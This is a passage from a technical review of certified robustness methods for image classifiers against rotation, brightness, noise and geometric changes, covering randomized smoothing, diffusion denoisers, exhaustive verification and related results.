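| Yang and colleagues | Transformations, bound penalty | Rotation within 5° | Tiny ImageNet | 17.4% |
| Korzh and colleagues | Transformations, consistency penalty | Brightness ±40% | ImageNet | 69% |
| Korzh and colleagues | Transformations, consistency penalty | Contrast and brightness ±40% | ImageNet | 62% |

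In the table, bound-based methods certify far more of the small CIFAR-10 pictures against small rotations than Fischer and colleagues do with smoothing, and their guarantee is stricter. Korzh and colleagues, by contrast, write that bound-based methods are known to give worse results than smoothing. Smoothing does have the advantage on full-sized ImageNet pictures. The largest classification dataset that Yang and colleagues certified is Tiny ImageNet, which has much smaller pictures and 200 classes.

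The guarantees also differ. Fischer and colleagues allow a 1% chance of error per certificate and Korzh and colleagues allow 0.1%, while the bound-based methods allow none. Yang and colleagues tested all 10,000 images, but the DeepG figures come from only 100, so the 86% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

Brightness ranges are even harder to compare. Yang and colleagues certify brightness only in combination with other changes, over ranges of ±0.01 or ±0.001. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, while a change of 40% is about 100 steps. However, Yang and colleagues include clipping in their brightness function, and Li and colleagues leave it out.

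Some methods, such as CC-Cert by Pautov and colleagues, estimate the probability that a model fails under a random transformation. This gives a weaker guarantee than one that covers the worst case, but Korzh and colleagues consider such estimates informative when a guarantee for every transformation parameter is infeasible. The methods do not require the network to reach a minimum accuracy, since a poor network gets a high failure probability.

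### Certificates for text and images together

More recent certificates cover systems that take several kinds of input. COMMIT (Huang et al., 2025) certifies systems that combine several sensors against geometric transformations. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu et al., 2026) certifies filters that detect harmful combinations of text and images against an attacker who may change some of the words and also make a pixel change of limited ℓ2 norm. It does not specifically cover rotation or brightness changes.

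One paper proves that separate certificates for the text and the image do not guarantee robustness when both are attacked, because an attack can stay within each limit and still change the joint decision. It solves this with a single Neyman–Pearson argument that covers both random word changes and pixel noise.

Their filter also needs less accuracy on the random copies than an ordinary smoothed classifier does. Instead of a majority, it requires only that the share of copies flagged as unsafe stays above a threshold τ, which may be far below one half. For pixel noise alone, the radius is

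σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)),

where p_A is now the share of copies flagged as unsafe. With τ at 0.5, a radius of one standard deviation requires 84.1% of the copies, as before. With τ at 0.1, it requires only 39%. A low threshold makes false alarms on harmless inputs more likely, and the certificate covers only "unsafe" decisions.

A lower threshold does not help if the random changes destroy what the model needs to recognise. Delattre and colleagues also tested a method that keeps only random parts of the text and the image. They used examples in which the text and the image are harmless alone but harmful together. The method certified none of these examples, because the share of copies flagged as unsafe fell below the threshold however much of the input it kept.

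## Certificates without augmentation training of the classifier

Li and colleagues certified 0.0% of the pictures when they smoothed an undefended network against a combination of transformations. Several methods now certify or check unmodified classifiers with much better results, so augmentation training of the classifier is not strictly necessary. Some of these methods add another component, which usually needs training on noisy or transformed pictures instead.

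### A denoiser in front of the classifier

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) starts from a claim similar to Li and colleagues'. Salman, Sun and colleagues write that randomized smoothing works in theory with any classifier, but that earlier work had to train the classifier specially to get nontrivial results. They avoid this by adding a denoiser, a second network that removes noise from pictures. For each random copy, they add Gaussian noise δ to the picture x, clean the result with the denoiser D and pass it to the unchanged classifier f. The smoothed label is the most common value of f(D(x + δ)).

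Cohen and colleagues' proof needs no changes, because it holds for any base classifier, including D and f combined. Now p_A is the share of noisy copies that the combined classifier labels correctly.

A denoiser can be trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the original picture. Salman and colleagues got better certificates by also training it so that the classifier gives the denoised picture the same label as the original. The resulting pictures had strange artifacts and looked worse to people, because the denoiser had partly learned to produce images the classifier recognises rather than clean photographs.

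Training the denoiser this way requires access to the classifier's internals. Without it, the denoiser can be trained with a substitute classifier, which worked almost as well on ImageNet. The table gives the certified accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for pixel changes within each of three ℓ2 radii.

| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no denoiser | 4% | 0% | 0% |
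| Undefended, denoiser trained with a substitute | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| Undefended, denoiser trained with the classifier itself | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| Trained on noisy pictures, no denoiser | 52% | 39% | 29% |

The denoiser closes more than half of the gap between the undefended classifier and the noise-trained one at radius 0.5, but much less at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 it comes closer to the noise-trained classifier, reaching 56% at radius 0.25, compared with 59% for that classifier and 7% for the undefended one.

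Salman and colleagues also put denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without being able to see or retrain the services' networks. In a small test with 100 pictures and 100 noisy copies of each, the denoisers improved the certified accuracy of all four. Although the classifier needs no training on noise, the denoiser still does, and Salman and colleagues trained a separate one for every noise level.

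### A ready-made diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model that others had trained to generate images. Such a model learns to recover pictures from noisy versions of the form

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α_t falls as the step t increases. To clean a picture with noise of standard deviation σ, they find the step at which σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, multiply the noisy picture by √α_t and run the model once. Image generation usually takes many steps, but repeating the usual steps here tends to add invented details that can turn the object into something else.

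On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined the diffusion model with BEiT, a large pretrained classifier, without changing either model's weights. They certified 71.1% of pictures at radius 0.5, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier methods they list. Part of this lead probably comes from BEiT, which is 88.6% accurate on unaltered pictures and was trained on extra data that the earlier methods did not use. In their table, an earlier method is slightly ahead at radii 1.5 and 2.0 and well ahead at 3.0 (23.4% compared with 13.1%), although they say their method is ahead up to a radius of 2.

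Another of their experiments shows that accuracy on noisy copies depends on the noise levels used to train the diffusion model. They trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with restricted noise levels and measured how well an unmodified classifier labelled the cleaned pictures. With a model trained only at σ = 0.25, the classifier was right on 79.0% of pictures at that noise level but on only 16.2% at σ = 0.5, where guessing would give 10%. With a model trained only at 0.5, it was right on 60.1% at 0.5 but on only 14.5% at 0.25, even though those pictures contained less noise. With the standard model, trained on a wide range of levels, it was right on 85.5% at 0.25 and 72.3% at 0.5.

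A denoiser therefore needs training on the smoothing noise, much as a base classifier does, and training on a range of noise levels works better than training only on the exact level used for smoothing. The robustness is "free" only in the sense that someone else has already trained the denoiser.

The classifier's own training still matters. Fine-tuning on cleaned images raised the certified accuracy of a network trained only on CIFAR-10 from 55.7% to 63.8% at radius 0.5. A network pretrained on a much larger collection started at 63.0% and rose only to 65.5%. Broader pretraining provided most of the gain that the first network got from fine-tuning.

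### Errors that the denoiser leaves behind

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, examine why fine-tuning helps. Covariate shift means that a model's inputs in use differ from those in its training. Here the classifier learned from clean photographs but receives cleaned ones. If ε is the true noise and ε̂ the diffusion model's estimate of it, the cleaned picture is

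x + σ(ε − ε̂).

Any error in the estimate remains in the cleaned picture, multiplied by σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that, for 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the cleaned picture differs more from the original as σ grows, both in pixel values and on a measure of visual similarity.

Their remedy does retrain the classifier, through augmentation training with noise chosen to cause errors. They draw random noise for a training picture, adjust it with a gradient step that makes the cleaned picture harder to classify, and fine-tune the classifier on the result.

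On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 62% with the pretrained classifier, 68% after fine-tuning on ordinary cleaned images and 74% after fine-tuning on harder ones. The test used only 100 images, so the gain from 68% to 74% amounts to six images. The CIFAR-10 results are more convincing because they come from 500 images, with accuracies of 45.2%, 57.0% and 62.8% for the same three classifiers. Fine-tuning the classifier clearly improves these certificates, but the pretrained classifier already achieved most of the ImageNet accuracy.

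### From pixel noise to brightness and rotation

All these denoising results are for changes of limited ℓ2 norm. Salman and colleagues note that other kinds of pixel noise would need a denoiser trained on that noise, but they do not discuss brightness or rotation.

For brightness, subtracting the picture's mean pixel value already cancels the attacker's shift, so no denoiser is needed. Contrast changes cancel too if the classifier also divides by the standard deviation s of the pixel values. With a mean of m, each value x becomes (x − m)/s, which the classifier then rescales to a typical brightness and contrast. If an attacker changes x to kx + b, with k positive, the mean becomes km + b and the standard deviation ks. The normalised value is then

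(kx + b − km − b)/(ks) = (x − m)/s,

exactly as before, so the label cannot change. This certificate needs no random copies, and the certified accuracy equals the classifier's accuracy on normalised pictures. How accurate an ordinary ImageNet network would be on them is an empirical question, but nobody would have to train it on brightened copies. The certificate again holds only without clipping.

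Blur is harder to undo because it removes detail. A network that restores the detail would probably have to learn from blurred images, so that network would need the augmentation training instead of the classifier, as with noise.

Li and colleagues' rotation certificate already adds pixel noise at each sampled angle, so a diffusion model could clean the noisy copies without changing the proof. But the diffusion model would have to clean rotated images with black corners, which look different from most of its training data. The classifier would also have to recognise the object at every sampled angle, which undefended networks often fail to do even without noise.

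There is still reason to try this, because heavy noise seems to account for much of the accuracy that Li and colleagues' trained rotation model lost. At the same noise level (0.5), Carlini and colleagues' system is 77.1% accurate on upright ImageNet pictures. Neither group tested the combination, which would take a lot of computation because every noisy copy at every angle would have to pass through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters.

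### Voting over synthesized radar views

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) leaves a pretrained classifier unchanged and replaces the random noise with random viewpoints. It works with radar images of military vehicles, whose appearance depends strongly on the direction of the radar. A generative model uses one image to produce new views of the same vehicle from random directions. The classifier labels each view, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

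On 500 images in ten classes, the classifier alone correctly labeled 90.0% of unaltered images and none after the strongest pixel attack. Voting over ten synthesized views raised accuracy to 94.7% on unaltered images and 94.2% under that attack. Against attacks that imitate extra radar reflections, accuracy was between about 86% and 93%.

These results are empirical, and Brignac and colleagues do not prove a certificate. A smoothing proof would need a limit on how far an attack on the original image can change the generated views, and nobody has established one. Ten views would also be too few for a useful certificate of the usual kind. Even if all ten get the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the label's true share of views is above about 50.1%.

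The attacks targeted only the classifier, not the generator and classifier together. Brignac and colleagues leave testing against attackers who know the whole defence to future work.

The paper also compares its method with ordinary randomized smoothing, which falls to 20.0% accuracy on unaltered images at a noise level of 0.02. This is a weak baseline, because they seem to have added noise to the inputs of the same pretrained classifier without training it on noisy images. Their method depends on training too, because the generator had to learn from radar images taken from many directions.

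### Checking every possible picture

Image files store whole-number pixel values at whole-number positions, so some transformations can produce only a limited number of different pictures from an original. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, which runs the classifier on all of them. If the label never changes, this proves, with no sampling error, that the classifier is robust to the transformation on the original picture.

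Brightness shifts of up to 100 of the 255 steps, or about 39%, give about 200 versions to check. Whole-pixel translations of up to 10 pixels in each direction give about 400. With VGG-19, an older ImageNet network, a laptop took 5 seconds per picture to check the brightness shifts and 8.6 seconds to check the translations. Rotation takes longer because, even within 2 degrees, a picture 224 pixels wide can have up to 95,496 distinct versions. This count assumes that each pixel moves to the nearest grid position, without the interpolation that image software normally uses. Combining transformations multiplies the number of versions, so brightness with translation needs about 80,000 checks.

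Across six pretrained ImageNet networks, changing the brightness changed the label for between 22 and 43 of the 200 versions on average, so the networks kept their label for roughly 80 to 90% of the shifts. This fits the idea that undefended networks do much better on average than at the worst shift. But the averages cover only ten pictures per network and do not show how many individual pictures would reach the 84.1% that a smoothing certificate for ±40% requires.

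Exhaustive checking is stricter than smoothing within the attack range, because a single wrong label prevents a proof, but it ignores how the network behaves outside that range. The certified accuracy it gives is the network's true worst-case accuracy, however the network was trained. For Li and colleagues' undefended ImageNet network and brightness shifts of up to 40%, a full check might confirm somewhat less than the 19.6% accuracy measured under random attacks. Clipping could change the number, but it would probably be well above zero.

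Pei and colleagues report that they verified 31.7% of images on average against three local filters and mirror reflection, using one network, MobileNet. The figure does not include brightness, translation or rotation. It counts images whose label stayed the same, whether or not the label was right.

Training still helped when Pei and colleagues retrained another network, VGG-16, on altered pictures that had changed its predicted label. The number of such failures fell by up to 60.2%.

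### Searching for the worst combination

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, which searches for the combination of rotation, shift and scaling that brings a network closest to an error. It measures closeness by the margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. The search starts with one box containing all the allowed parameters and tests its centre. It then repeatedly picks boxes that are large or have a low margin at the centre and splits them into thirds.

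For all three transformations combined, GeoRobust needed about 1,300 tests and 4.5 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 100,000 tests and 251 seconds for a grid search. By both methods, a pretrained ResNet-50 withstood the attack on 46% of pictures.

Wang and colleagues count a picture as verified if the lowest margin found stays positive after they subtract a safety allowance. The allowance is the steepest slope seen so far multiplied by the distance to the edge of the box. If the lowest margin is 0.3, the steepest slope is 0.1 per degree and the box extends 2 degrees either way, the estimated minimum is 0.1 and the picture counts as verified. But if the slope between two tested angles is actually 0.2 per degree, the margin could fall to −0.1. The estimate also covers only the box with the lowest margin found, so it can miss a failure in another box.

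If the network's slope is bounded, the search will eventually find the worst case, but knowing when to stop requires knowing the bound. "Verified" therefore means strong evidence here rather than strict proof. Smoothing certificates can also be wrong, but their probability of error has a known upper bound.

Wang and colleagues tested 18 pretrained ImageNet networks against rotations within 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and 10% changes in scale. None of the networks had been trained specifically for this test. Verified accuracy ranged from 9.0% for a ResNet-34 to 58.2% for the large version of BEiT. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks are more robust, but there are clear exceptions. Swin has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, but its verified accuracy was 13.2%, compared with 31.1% for ResNet-50.

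The basic BEiT reached 52.0%, while a vision transformer of similar size reached 34.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that BEiT's way of learning from images may help. Pretraining data and augmentation could matter as well, since the test does not separate their effects from those of the architecture. The networks still have to be accurate on transformed pictures, and the best ones apparently gained that accuracy during pretraining. For smaller tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used networks that Li and colleagues had already trained on transformed pictures, so those results don't show how networks without such training would perform.

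### Symmetric architectures and orientation correction

A classifier can also get some robustness to rotation from its design. The simplest way is to run a network on a square picture and on copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, then average the four outputs. If an attacker turns the picture by 90 degrees, the network receives the same four pictures in a different order, so the average stays the same. The proof is exact because these rotations only move pixels to new positions. But the predicted label may be wrong if the network cannot recognise objects that lie sideways or upside down.

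Other architectures build the symmetry into every layer, so that a sideways panda produces the same internal features as an upright one, only rearranged. A final step that ignores the arrangement then gives both the same label, so training on upright pictures is enough. But such a network cannot tell a 6 from a 9 if one is exactly the other turned upside down.

The symmetry is only approximate for a rotation of 10 degrees, because the rotated pixels no longer fall on the grid. A certificate would again need a bound on the interpolation error, as in Fischer et al. and Li et al.

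Another approach is to estimate how far a picture is tilted and turn it back before classifying it. If every extra degree of rotation raises the estimate by exactly one degree, the classifier always receives the object at the same angle. An ordinary classifier would then need no training on tilted pictures, but the angle estimator would have to be reliable on them and would normally be trained on rotated examples.

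Jaderberg and colleagues introduced the spatial transformer in 2015 as a module that lets a network learn to transform its own input. Wang and colleagues use it only to apply the attacker's changes. They prove that the module's output changes at a limited rate, but this does not show that a learned correction would use the right angle. Rotating an image back resamples it a second time, so a certificate for the whole system would have to cover both the error in the angle and the remaining pixel differences.
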